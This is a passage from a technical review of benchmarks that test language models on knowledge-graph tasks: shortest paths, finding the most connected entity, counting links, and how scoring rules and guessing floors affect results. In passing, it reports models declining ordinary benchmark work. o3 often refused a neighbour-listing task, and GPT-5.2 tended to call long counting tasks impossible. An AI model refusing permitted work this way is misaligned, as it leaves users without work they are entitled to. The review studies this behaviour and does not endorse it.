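Shortest paths are a poor guide to the reasoning for longer questions. On questions that need four links, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths belonged to the correct reasoning, and more than 72% of the triples in the correct reasoning were not on any shortest path. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly when given the right triples. When given the triples on the shortest paths instead, it did worse the further the answer was from the starting entity.

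Three programs that learn which triples to fetch for a question led to 3 to 6 more correct answers per hundred questions when trained on the correct reasoning instead of the shortest paths. The gain was negligible for questions that need a single link.

These results concern questions that specify a relationship, such as "grandchild". If the question only asks how two entities connect, there is no correct reasoning to compare the path with, and the shortest path may well be a sensible answer. But a short path through a hub can be nearly meaningless. Any two members of the World Trade Organization are at most two links apart if the graph records their membership, which reveals little about the pair.

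A shortest-path score is therefore better evidence of search than of understanding how things are related. To test that understanding, a tester can name the relations in the question and pick a case where the shortcut leads to a different answer. One such question in the worked graph is "Estoria has diplomatic relations with two countries. Which group do both belong to?" The correct answer is the Northern League, but a model that uses Estoria's own membership will answer the Harbour Pact. The question about Gregory's grandchild cannot expose a shortcut, because both routes end at "saint".

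## Highest-degree node: finding the most connected entity

The most connected entity in the worked graph depends on which links count. Arvenia has the most outgoing links, with three. The Northern League has the most incoming links and the most in total, with four.

| Entity | Outgoing | Incoming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Belmora | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Corlund | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dravia | 2 | 1 | 3 |
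| Estoria | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fenwick | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Northern League | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tesh | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harbour Pact | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To fill in this table, a reader goes through all twelve triples, adds one to the outgoing count of each triple's subject and one to the incoming count of its object, and keeps every count until the end to compare them.

A reader who overlooks (Fenwick, member of, Northern League) counts only three links for the League, which ties it with five countries and can change the answer. The same mistake doesn't change the answer to the question about incoming links, because the League still has three, while Corlund and Tesh have two each.

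### Margins and ties

Whether a counting error affects the answer depends on the margin between the highest and second-highest counts. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of missing each link, only two entities are in contention, and the reader picks one at random if their counts come out equal.

| Links of the winner | Links of the runner-up | Chance of an exact tally for the winner | Chance of naming the winner |
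|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 21 | 20 | 11% | 68% |

The reader almost never counts the most connected entity's links exactly, but it is nearly certain to answer correctly when that entity has nine more links than any other. When the entity has only one more, the reader is wrong about a third of the time. A tester should therefore record this margin for every question. Markowitz and colleagues do not report margins, and their sampling does not control them.

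The older *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation* (2023) generates graphs of people who know one another and asks which person is known by the most others. Each person is known by two others, except one who is known by three or four. The margin is therefore always one or two links, so a larger graph tests whether a model can keep more tallies without making the top count any closer to the rest. *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this task in a set run on more than 30 models.

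Random deletion can also leave two entities tied for first place. The tester can discard such graphs, accept either entity, or state a tie-breaking rule in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues state one in a question about airports, where the alphabetically last code wins a tie. Their maximum-degree task avoids ties by asking for the number of links instead of the entity, but then a model that miscounts the top entity's links gets the answer wrong even if that entity leads by a wide margin. Markowitz and colleagues do not describe a rule for ties.

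The prompt should also make clear that the question is about links and not neighbours, since the two counts can differ.

### Links that stand together and links that scatter

The worked graph is sorted by subject, so Arvenia's three links fill lines 1 to 3, but the League's four links are on lines 3, 5, 7 and 12. In a list of 200 triples, the links of an entity like the League could be spread over more than 2,000 tokens.

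Markowitz and colleagues found that models did much better at naming the entity with the most outgoing links than the one with the most incoming links. They attribute this gap to the placement of links in the text, since all five of their formats list an entity's outgoing links next to each other. The gap was smallest in RDF Turtle.

Position may not be the whole explanation. In the Countries graph, 51,952 of the 63,313 triples link a country to another kind of entity, such as a language or an event. These other entities appear mostly as objects, so a question about outgoing links has fewer plausible answers than one about incoming links.

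A tester can distinguish between the two explanations by sorting the same triples by object. In the worked graph, the League's links then fill lines 7 to 10, while Arvenia's are on lines 1, 2 and 7. Incoming questions should become easier than outgoing ones if position causes the gap, but outgoing questions should stay easier if the number of plausible answers causes it.

Adding a reverse link for every triple, as Tian and colleagues tried, would also bring each entity's incoming links together. The same entity would still have the most links in total, but questions about only incoming or only outgoing links would become meaningless, because every entity would have equal numbers of both.

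### The scores of seven models

Highest-degree node was the second-hardest of the five tasks, with a mean score of 0.124. Only shortest path was harder. This surprised Markowitz and colleagues, who had expected the score to be closer to those of the two counting tasks. The table gives the scores with real names.

| Model | Triple list | YAML | JSON | RDF Turtle | JSON-LD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
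| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.122 |
| Nova Pro | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.102 |
| Nova Lite | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

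Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more than three times as high as any other model, and the other six averaged 0.079. Its lead was widest with Turtle, where it scored 0.59. Turtle also had the smallest gap between questions about incoming and outgoing links, so Claude may have gained mainly on the incoming ones. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse with Turtle than with a triple list, and Meyer's group found JSON-LD better for such questions across 41 models, so Turtle's advantage is not general.

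Most of the improvement with invented names also came from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.396 to 0.490 and Nova Pro from 0.122 to 0.202, while Llama 3.3 70B fell slightly. GPT-4o mini improved most with the triple list, from 0.14 to 0.27.

Testers should report scores for the three directions separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. If the questions are split evenly, a model that answers every outgoing question correctly and no others scores about 0.33, which is close to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in four of the five formats.

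### Shortcuts

A model can sometimes name the right entity without counting links. In a triple list, an entity's name appears once for each of its links, so the most common name belongs to the entity with the highest total degree. Markowitz and colleagues suggest this explains why the triple list did best on this task, with a mean of 0.144 against 0.123 for JSON and 0.107 for YAML.

In JSON, a subject's name appears once, however many links follow it, so Arvenia appears once while the League still appears four times. The most common name therefore reflects only incoming links. In Turtle and JSON-LD, each name appears once, as a label, and only the codes repeat. Claude's score with Turtle therefore cannot come from noticing frequent names, although frequent codes could have helped.

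A tester can block this shortcut by choosing questions for which the most common name is the wrong answer. When the worked graph is written as a triple list, the question about outgoing links is one of these, because the most common name is the Northern League, which has no outgoing links.

With real names, a model might also pick the most famous country, since the entities that models know best tend to have many links, as Sahu and colleagues found. Invented names remove this clue.

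The order of the list can also reveal the answer. Arvenia comes first in the worked graph, so a model that always named the first entity would get the question about outgoing edges right. Assigning names at random before sorting the list varies the position of the most connected entity.

A tester can measure how well each shortcut works by applying it as a fixed rule to every question, for instance by always answering with the most common name. If a rule scores about as well as a model does, the model's score is not evidence that the model is counting.

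### The score from guessing

Guessing at random in a graph of 100 entities would score 0.01. But Markowitz and colleagues build each graph around ten seed entities, which tend to have the most links, so picking one of the seeds at random would score about 0.1.

This floor of 0.10 is inferred from the construction, since Markowitz and colleagues report no such baseline. The true figure could be lower, because an organisation that several seeds belong to could have the most incoming links. It could also be higher for a guesser who notices which seed has the longest block of links.

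Four of the seven models scored between 0.098 and 0.122, which is no better overall than this guess. They may still have counted outgoing links with some success and failed on the rest.

Gemini 1.5 Flash gave one correct answer in 1,000 prompts, including those with invented names, where blind guessing would have produced about ten. A score that low suggests a systematic cause, such as answers in a form that exact match rejects. Markowitz and colleagues tried less strict marking only on the shortest-path task, so it is unclear how many correct answers exact match missed here. Reading a few dozen replies would probably show what went wrong.

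### Degree questions before 2024

Early graph tests named an entity and asked for its degree. Guo, Du and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4Graph*, took pieces of citation networks, in which the entities are academic papers, and asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 "What is the degree of node X?" Each piece contained 10 to 20 papers and about 40 links.

The model answered 44.9% of these questions correctly when the graph was a list of links and 15.2% when it was a list of each paper's neighbours. It scored 40.2% with GraphML and 20.9% with GML, two markup languages for graphs. The low score for neighbour lists is odd, because the answer should be little more than the length of one list. By contrast, grouping the neighbours helped PaLM 62B to name them in tests by Fatemi and colleagues.

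The position of the question also mattered. With a list of links, moving the question from before the graph to after it cut the score from 44.9% to 20.5%, but with neighbour lists the same move raised it from 15.2% to 26.3%. Guo and colleagues conclude that putting the question first generally helps because it gives the model context for reading the graph. That benefit is probably smaller for a highest-degree question, which specifies what to count but includes no name to look for.

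These scores have little bearing on current models, or on highest-degree questions, since the tally for a named entity has to be exact.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

A reliable way to answer the highest-degree question is to regroup the list of links by entity. Maurya and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks*, tested this step on its own by giving three models a graph as a list of links and asking them to list each entity's neighbours. As the graphs grew, all three models left out more links and invented more, though reasoning models made fewer errors than the others. Maurya and Liu replaced OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1 in this experiment because o3 often refused the task or ran out of time.

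A reasoning model can easily regroup a graph of 200 triples, since the rewritten graph would take about as many tokens as the original list, roughly 2,600. Reasoning also helped in the maximum-degree task of Zhang and colleagues, where Qwen3 32B's score on graphs of 31 to 50 entities more than doubled when it was allowed to reason. The best models of late 2026 would therefore very likely score far above 0.396 on the questions of Markowitz and colleagues if they are allowed to write out their working.

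Small models still have trouble when they must count the links themselves. Utsha, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks*, asked Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B which of two entities has more links, a task where guessing would score about 50%. With the links written as sentences, the models answered 37.0% of these questions correctly for a network of yeast proteins and 54.3% for a network of drug interactions.

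This failure was partly due to prompt length. Across all the questions in the study, about 40% of the prompts with sentences exceeded the 24,576-token limit, so the models could not answer them.

The models answered about 95% of the questions correctly on both networks when a program first analysed the network and described each entity's role, for example as a hub. The descriptions also included the measurements behind each role, so the models may only have had to compare two numbers the program had calculated. The result is good evidence for letting a program do the counting, but little evidence of whether the models can do it themselves.

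Utsha and colleagues also found evidence that the most connected entity may not be the most important one. In their yeast network, 30.9% of all proteins were essential, meaning that the cell cannot survive without them. Only 24.7% of the 85 proteins with the most links were essential, compared with 56.5% of the 85 that lie most often on the shortest paths between others. A tester should therefore ask which entity "has the most links", because a model could reasonably give a different answer if asked for the "most important" or "most central" one.

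## Aggregation: counting links

A model that miscounts links can still name the most connected entity if that entity leads by enough. But when a question asks for the count itself, one missed link makes the answer wrong. Markowitz and colleagues ask for such counts in their two aggregation tasks, one for links and one for neighbours.

### The two formulas on the worked graph

The first question names an entity s, a relation r and a direction. Its answer is one of these two numbers:

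```
outgoing count = number of triples (s, r, e), for any entity e
incoming count = number of triples (e, r, s), for any entity e
```

If s is the Northern League, r is "member of" and the direction is incoming, four triples match. Their subjects are Arvenia, Belmora, Dravia and Fenwick, so the answer is 4. The worked graph has a fifth "member of" triple, but it is not counted because its object is the Harbour Pact.

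The second question names only an entity s and a relation r:

```
neighbour count = number of entities e for which the graph contains
                  (s, any relation, e) or (e, any relation, s)
                  and also (e, r, any entity)
```

With Estoria as s and "member of" as r, the reader first finds Estoria's three neighbours and then checks each of them.

| Neighbour of Estoria | Outgoing "member of" link | Counts? |
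|---|---|---|
| Dravia | to the Northern League | yes |
| Fenwick | to the Northern League | yes |
| Harbour Pact | none | no |

The answer is 2. A model will answer 3 if it adds Estoria's own membership of the Harbour Pact, or if it ignores link direction and counts the Harbour Pact because a "member of" link touches it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which mistake the model made.

### Choosing the answer before the question

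In the worked graph, 18 combinations of entity, relation and direction have at least one link. Fourteen of them have exactly one, three have two, and one, the Northern League's incoming "member of" links, has four. If a tester drew combinations at random from these 18, a model that always answered 1 would score about 78%.

Markowitz and colleagues avoid this by working backwards. They compute the count for every possible question about the graph, list the different counts that occur, pick one of these at random, and then pick a question that has this answer. In the worked graph the counts are 1, 2 and 4, so always answering 1 would score only a third. (As written, their formula also allows questions whose answer is 0, which would make four possible answers.)

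The method has two side effects. Small answers are still the most common across the whole test, because nearly every graph contains a relation that occurs once for some entity, while few contain one that occurs twelve times. Large answers nearly always belong to hubs, so a model could gain by guessing high whenever it recognises one. In the worked graph, the only question with the answer 4 is about the Northern League, so a third of the questions would be about it. Shirai and colleagues deal with the first problem by limiting how often each answer occurs across the whole test. For the second, a tester can also ask about rare relations of hubs.

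### Scores by model and format

The mean score was 0.423 for counting links and 0.443 for counting neighbours. The table gives scores with real names.

| Model | Links, triple list | Links, JSON | Links, five formats | Neighbours, triple list | Neighbours, JSON | Neighbours, five formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
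| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Nova Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Nova Lite | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Six of the seven models scored between 0.41 and 0.50 on counting links, so the task separates them poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 98% of single facts but got only half of the counts right.

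JSON was the best format for both tasks. On counting links it averaged 0.481, against 0.457 for YAML and 0.436 for the triple list. Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to how JSON and YAML group an entity's outgoing links by relation, which makes the answer the length of a single list. Grouping doesn't help with incoming links, and the advantage was small. With invented names, JSON led the triple list by 0.027 on links and 0.008 on neighbours, and YAML scored slightly below the triple list on neighbours.

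### Accuracy and the size of the count

Markowitz and colleagues also grouped the link-counting results by the correct count. When there was one link to count, the models were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 50% up to four links, then dropped quickly to about 10%.

In a simple model of this decline, a reader finds each link with probability 0.85, independently of the others, and answers correctly only after finding them all.

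| Links to count | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | over 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.52 | over 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | about 0.10 |

The prediction fits up to four links, but at ten it is about twice the observed figure. Some of the difference may arise because large counts tend to involve hubs, whose links are often incoming and therefore scattered through the text. The results for large counts also come from few distinct questions, each repeated for every model and format.

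A cleaner experiment suggests that the simple model is wrong for language models that answer without reasoning. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid 1 to 20 short records about cities in passages of unrelated essays and asked how many records there were. They tested 12 pairs of settings or models, each with reasoning on and off. In 1,000-token passages with reasoning off, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. If the models had a constant chance of catching each record, 30% accuracy at ten records would imply about 70% at three and 9% at twenty. So the models count small numbers almost perfectly, then fail more suddenly than missed records alone would explain. Shan and colleagues suggest that the models do find the records, but that their internal representations of neighbouring counts, such as nine and ten,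 get closer together as the count grows.

### Why two hops were no harder

Counting neighbours needs a second round of lookup, yet the models scored slightly higher on it than on counting links. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.53 on triple retrieval, about the same as guessing, but it still scored 0.35 on counting neighbours, and 0.43 to 0.44 with the three plain formats. With the triple list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the same questions, only 0.01 higher than Llama. A model that can hardly confirm a single fact is unlikely to follow two rounds of lookup, so many of the answers must be easy to guess, probably because they are small numbers.

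Relative to this weak model's scores, counting neighbours is the harder task. With the triple list, the other six models averaged 0.51 on neighbours, 0.08 above Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.47 on links, 0.22 above it. But Llama 3.2 1B is only a rough stand-in for a guesser. A model that always gave the same answer would score the same in every format, but Llama 3.2 1B's score fell to 0.16 with Turtle. A better baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer, which a tester can compute from the answer key.

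The formula also makes some questions easier than they look, because the triple that makes an entity a neighbour can also be the link the question asks about. If the question is how many of the Northern League's neighbours have an outgoing "member of" link, all four qualify through their links to the League itself. The answer is again 4, and one round of lookup is enough to find it. To require two rounds, a tester can exclude links back to the named entity, and has to state this in the prompt.

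Finally, some mistakes don't affect a count of neighbours. A neighbour with three "borders" links counts once, so a reader who misses two of them still gets the right total. In Turtle and JSON-LD, where every step also means translating codes, the extra lookups do seem to lower the mean score, which was 0.37 for links and 0.34 for neighbours.

### Why counting in one pass is difficult

Attention computes weighted averages, which do not preserve totals. In an example from Yehudai and colleagues, writing a text twice in a row doubles every count in it but leaves the average over its tokens unchanged. A transformer with no information about positions would therefore give the same answer for both texts. It could still report a proportion, such as the share of triples with the relation "member of".

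Position information removes this obstacle. Besides the one-layer method described earlier, Yehudai and colleagues analyse a method that gives each possible token its own slot in the list of numbers the network keeps for each position. Averaging these lists over the text fills each slot with that token's share of the text, and multiplying the share by the known length gives the count.

The tally sheet is exact only if the network has at least as many slots as there are possible tokens. Real models have far fewer. Qwen3 8B, the main model studied in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), keeps 4,096 numbers per position for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Tokens therefore have to share slots, and a frequent name can distort the count of another.

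Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often each token occurred, using vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens and widths of 16 to 64 numbers per position. Errors rose as the vocabulary grew, and once it was much larger than the width, the networks did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and attention heads delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones.

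Finding the most common token, which resembles finding the highest-degree node, requires keeping a count for every different token at once. A proof for a single layer shows that the amount of information attention can carry must grow with the number of different tokens or the length of the text, whichever is smaller. It uses the same puzzle that Sanford and colleagues used for paths, in which Alice and Bob compare lists.

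*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express very complicated conditions on counts, including any combination of polynomial inequalities. This conflicts with the results above less than it seems to. A network that counts exactly may exist, but Yehudai and colleagues show that its weights must grow very large when tokens share slots, and they argue that training is unlikely to find such weights.

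Training data also affects counting accuracy. When Yehudai and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for an immediate count, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse as the text grew longer. Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, which had seen more code, mathematics or synthetic logic in training, made much smaller errors, but these also grew with the length of the text and the number of different tokens.

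### Where the count goes wrong inside a model

Researchers use probes to find out whether a model that answers wrongly has still computed the right count. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that predicts a quantity from the numbers inside the network.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in 1,300 bracketed lists, each 3 to 15 items long. The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time.

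Because of these habits, a test in which many correct answers happen to be 12 would overstate how well Qwen2.5 32B counts. Longer or stranger names may do little harm. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This fits the benchmark results, in which invented country names barely changed the scores for counting links.

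Garcia found a similar gap between the internal count and the answer in models of 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. The probes recovered counts almost perfectly, but the direction in which the count varied was almost at right angles to the directions that produce the output digits. The angle is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

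Garcia retrained only the part of Qwen3 8B's output layer that produces the nine digits, which raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits. Accuracy was 0% when the model wrote freely. Retraining a small part of the attention mechanism instead raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%. So a large part of the fault lies in moving the count to the place where the model writes its answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis for repeated tokens and calls the fault a routing failure.

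A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. It might detect length instead of count, because a list of only the items gets longer as the count rises. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested for this with sequences in which a target item appeared among other items. They could read the count and the length separately in all six models they examined. Changing the readable count at the last position of the prompt left the answer unchanged, but shifting it at every item's position, halfway through the network, moved the answer in three of the six models.

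The internal count also becomes less accurate as it grows. Past the length at which a model stopped counting correctly, none of the probes Dai and Fan fitted could recover the exact number. Shan and colleagues tried to identify the running count, from one to ten, from Qwen3 8B's internal state at each record, and succeeded 46% of the time with reasoning off. So for a list of a dozen items, the right count is often present inside the model but missing from its answer, while for longer lists the internal count itself becomes imprecise.

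### Tallying in writing

Written steps help a model count because they let it update the count as often as necessary. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that counting is naturally a chain of single steps, and that a transformer can take only as many steps in one pass as it has layers.

Shan and colleagues observed this change inside their models. When a model answered without reasoning, certain attention heads spread their weight over all the records. When it reasoned, it wrote the records out one at a time, and just before each one, these heads concentrated on the next record in the passage. The running count also became much easier to identify, with its value identifiable 98% of the time in Qwen3 8B, up from 46%. Averaged over all counts and passage lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

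Here the simple model of independent misses fits better, because a written tally consists of separate lookups. Even if each lookup succeeds 99% of the time, a count of a hundred will be right only 37% of the time. Longer prompts make each lookup less reliable. With reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B counted five records correctly every time in 1,000-token passages, but only 43% of the time in 20,000-token passages. Without reasoning, it scored 33% on the longer passages.

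Small models can also make mistakes in the counting itself. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 write out its steps, its accuracy still fell steeply as the text got longer. It sometimes wrote as if it were running a computer program, or lost its place and added tokens that were not in the text.

A tally works only if the items are distinguishable. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items and measured the longest string each model usually counted exactly. The median was 50 items and the best was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. They also compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They explain that a note such as "25 so far" is useless if nothing in the string marks where the 25th item was.

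Links in a knowledge graph avoid this problem because each has a different entity at its other end. A model can write "Arvenia 1, Belmora 2, Dravia 3, Fenwick 4" and check every entry against the graph. The figures for identical items therefore probably understate how many links a reasoning model can count. They may overstate it for models that answer immediately, because the links to count in a graph are always mixed with other links. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with others, six open models gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably in uniform strings.

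### Counting over long inputs

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests counting over much longer prompts. In the synthetic half of the benchmark, each prompt is a series of short texts, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model has to classify every text and answer questions about the totals, such as how many messages are spam, which label is most common, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. A prompt of 8,000 tokens holds about 140 text messages, and one of 128,000 tokens holds over 2,000.

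The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions about dice rolls and spells, which fans had already counted by hand.

A numeric answer scores 0.75 to the power of its error, so being off by one gives 0.75 and being off by five gives 0.24. Answers that are labels, dates or users score only if they match exactly. The scores below are out of 100 and cover the synthetic half.

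| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

To see whether classifying or counting caused the decline, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label of every text. The task then closely resembles counting links of one relation, since each line includes the label to be counted. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was no larger for longer prompts, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant lines and adding them up.

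Some of the low scores come from models failing to give a count, not from miscounting. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of its replies, apparently because it labelled texts one by one until it ran out of room. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 tended to call the task impossible. At the same length, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of these right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Reporting only the overall score would therefore make GPT-5.2 look worse at counting than GPT-5, when it mainly refuses more often.

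Newer models still have this difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier versions, but every model's scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. The test normally limited each reply to 16,000 tokens, which may not leave room for a complete tally. GraphNIAH asks counting questions about long graphs.

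### Counting over tables

A table is much like a knowledge graph. Each row stands for an entity and each column for a relation, and answering a question such as "How many airlines land in Flint?" requires counting the matching cells. As with incoming links, the matches may be anywhere in the text.

In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) asked five models to look up, count and add values in tables of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human ones more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini did best on the larger tables.

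| Size of tables in tokens | Lookup | Count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.6% | 70.6% | 54.5% |
| 2,000 | 69.5% | 57.1% | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 49.8% | 35.9% |
| 6,000 | 68.5% | 38.5% | 16.1% |
| 8,000 | 64.0% | 32.2% | 14.8% |

Lookup accuracy stayed between 64% and 70%, apart from an unexplained low score on the smallest tables, while counting accuracy fell by more than half. The gap between them grew from 12 points at 2,000 tokens to 32 points at 8,000. Schnabel and colleagues' classification predicts this widening gap, but Sanford and colleagues' does not. The evidence is indirect, because larger tables add irrelevant rows as well as rows to count.

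None of the other four models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, got more than 12.5% of the lookups right at 8,000 tokens. Their counts were therefore bound to be wrong, and don't show whether these models can keep a total. Larger models also struggle with long tables. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), which mixes several kinds of question, GPT-4o answered 28.9% correctly on long tables with a regular structure and 27.1% on long tables that mixed structured columns with free text.

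## Scoring the answers and judging whether a difference is real

The shortest path from Corlund to Estoria in the worked graph is Corlund, Tesh, Dravia, Estoria. A model may give exactly that path, include it in a paragraph of working, or leave out Tesh, and the score for each reply depends on the scoring rule.

### Exact match, flexible matching and F1

Exact match accepts only a reply identical to a correct answer. Flexible matching first extracts the answer from the surrounding text and then compares it. F1 treats the answer as a set of items and gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the items in the reply that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that the reply includes:

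```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The table applies the three rules to five replies, with F1 calculated on the extracted path.

| Reply | Exact match | Flexible matching | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corlund, Tesh, Dravia, Estoria | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some lines of working that end with this path | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corlund, Dravia, Estoria (leaves out Tesh) | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Corlund, Belmora, Northern League, Dravia, Estoria (valid, one link too long) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
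| Corlund, Estoria (an invented link) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

F1 is a poor rule for scoring paths because it ignores order and gives credit for the two ends, which the question supplies. As a result, an invented link scores as much as a real path that is slightly too long. Wang and colleagues avoid this in NLGraph by basing partial credit on how many shorter paths exist.

F1 suits questions whose answer is a list, such as "Which entities are members of the Northern League?" The reply "Arvenia, Belmora, Dravia, Estoria" includes one wrong item and misses one correct item, so it scores 0.75. But a model that named all six countries would score 0.80, so a tester who uses F1 also has to calculate how lazy answers score. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports exact match and partial credit side by side, which shows how many failures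 were near misses.

### How the rule changed a finding

When Markowitz and colleagues marked the shortest-path replies flexibly instead of by exact match, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.000 and 0.002. Models that had kept to the requested layout scored the same as before. With Turtle and JSON-LD, Llama's new scores were very high, like Nova Pro's exact-match scores of 0.50 and 0.42, and Claude did slightly better with those formats than with the others.

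A change of that size in one task also affects the mean over all five. Llama's mean was 0.326 with Turtle and 0.460 with JSON. If its path score with Turtle had been 0.50 instead of 0.01, its Turtle mean would have been 0.424, and most of JSON's apparent advantage would have disappeared unless Llama's path score with JSON had also risen.

Flexible matching can mark a wrong answer right. Suppose the Northern League has 4 members, but a model writes "Arvenia 1, Belmora 2, Dravia 3, Fenwick 4, Estoria 5" and answers 5. A rule that looks for the correct number anywhere in the reply finds the 4 and accepts the answer. The tester should therefore ask for the final answer after a fixed phrase, such as "Answer:", and compare only what follows it. Before comparing, the program should ignore capitals, full stops and a leading "the". With Turtle and JSON-LD, it also has to handle entity codes such as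 "ex:4". Markowitz and colleagues tell models to answer with an entity's label, so exact match rejects the code even when it refers to the right entity.

Following the layout is a useful skill, and software that reads a model's output may depend on it. Reporting both scores separates this skill from the ability to read a graph.

### Means beside floors

Guessing scores far higher on some tasks than on others, so the five mean scores alone are not a reliable ranking of difficulty. The last column of the next table gives each mean's position between the floor and a perfect score, calculated as (mean − floor) / (1 − floor).

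| Task | Mean | Floor | Source of the floor | Share of the way to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | 0.862 | 0.50 | half the answers are yes | 0.72 |
| Counting neighbours | 0.443 | about 0.43 | score of the weakest model | 0.02 |
| Counting links | 0.423 | about 0.27 | score of the weakest model | 0.21 |
| Highest-degree node | 0.124 | about 0.10 | picking one of the ten seeds | 0.03 |
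| Shortest path | 0.075 | about 0 | picking a chain at random | 0.08 |

Only the floor for triple retrieval is exact. For the two counting tasks, the table uses Llama 3.2 1B's average score with the triple list, YAML and JSON as a rough estimate of what a guesser would score. The true floors are lower if that model counted some small numbers correctly. If a typical graph contained five different counts, always answering 1 would score about 0.20 on both tasks, and the last column would be 0.30 for neighbours and 0.28 for links. For shortest path, a guesser who always put a hub between the two entities would score above 0.

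Triple retrieval remains the easiest task under any of these assumptions. Counting neighbours is the second easiest by mean score, but it may be as easy as counting links, or the models may do barely better than guessing on it. Shortest path is no longer clearly the hardest, especially since exact-match scoring marked some correct paths wrong.

### The uncertainty of 100 questions

Each score for one model, task and format rests on 100 questions, and another 100 drawn in the same way would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate by how much. The standard error of a score made up of zeros and ones is

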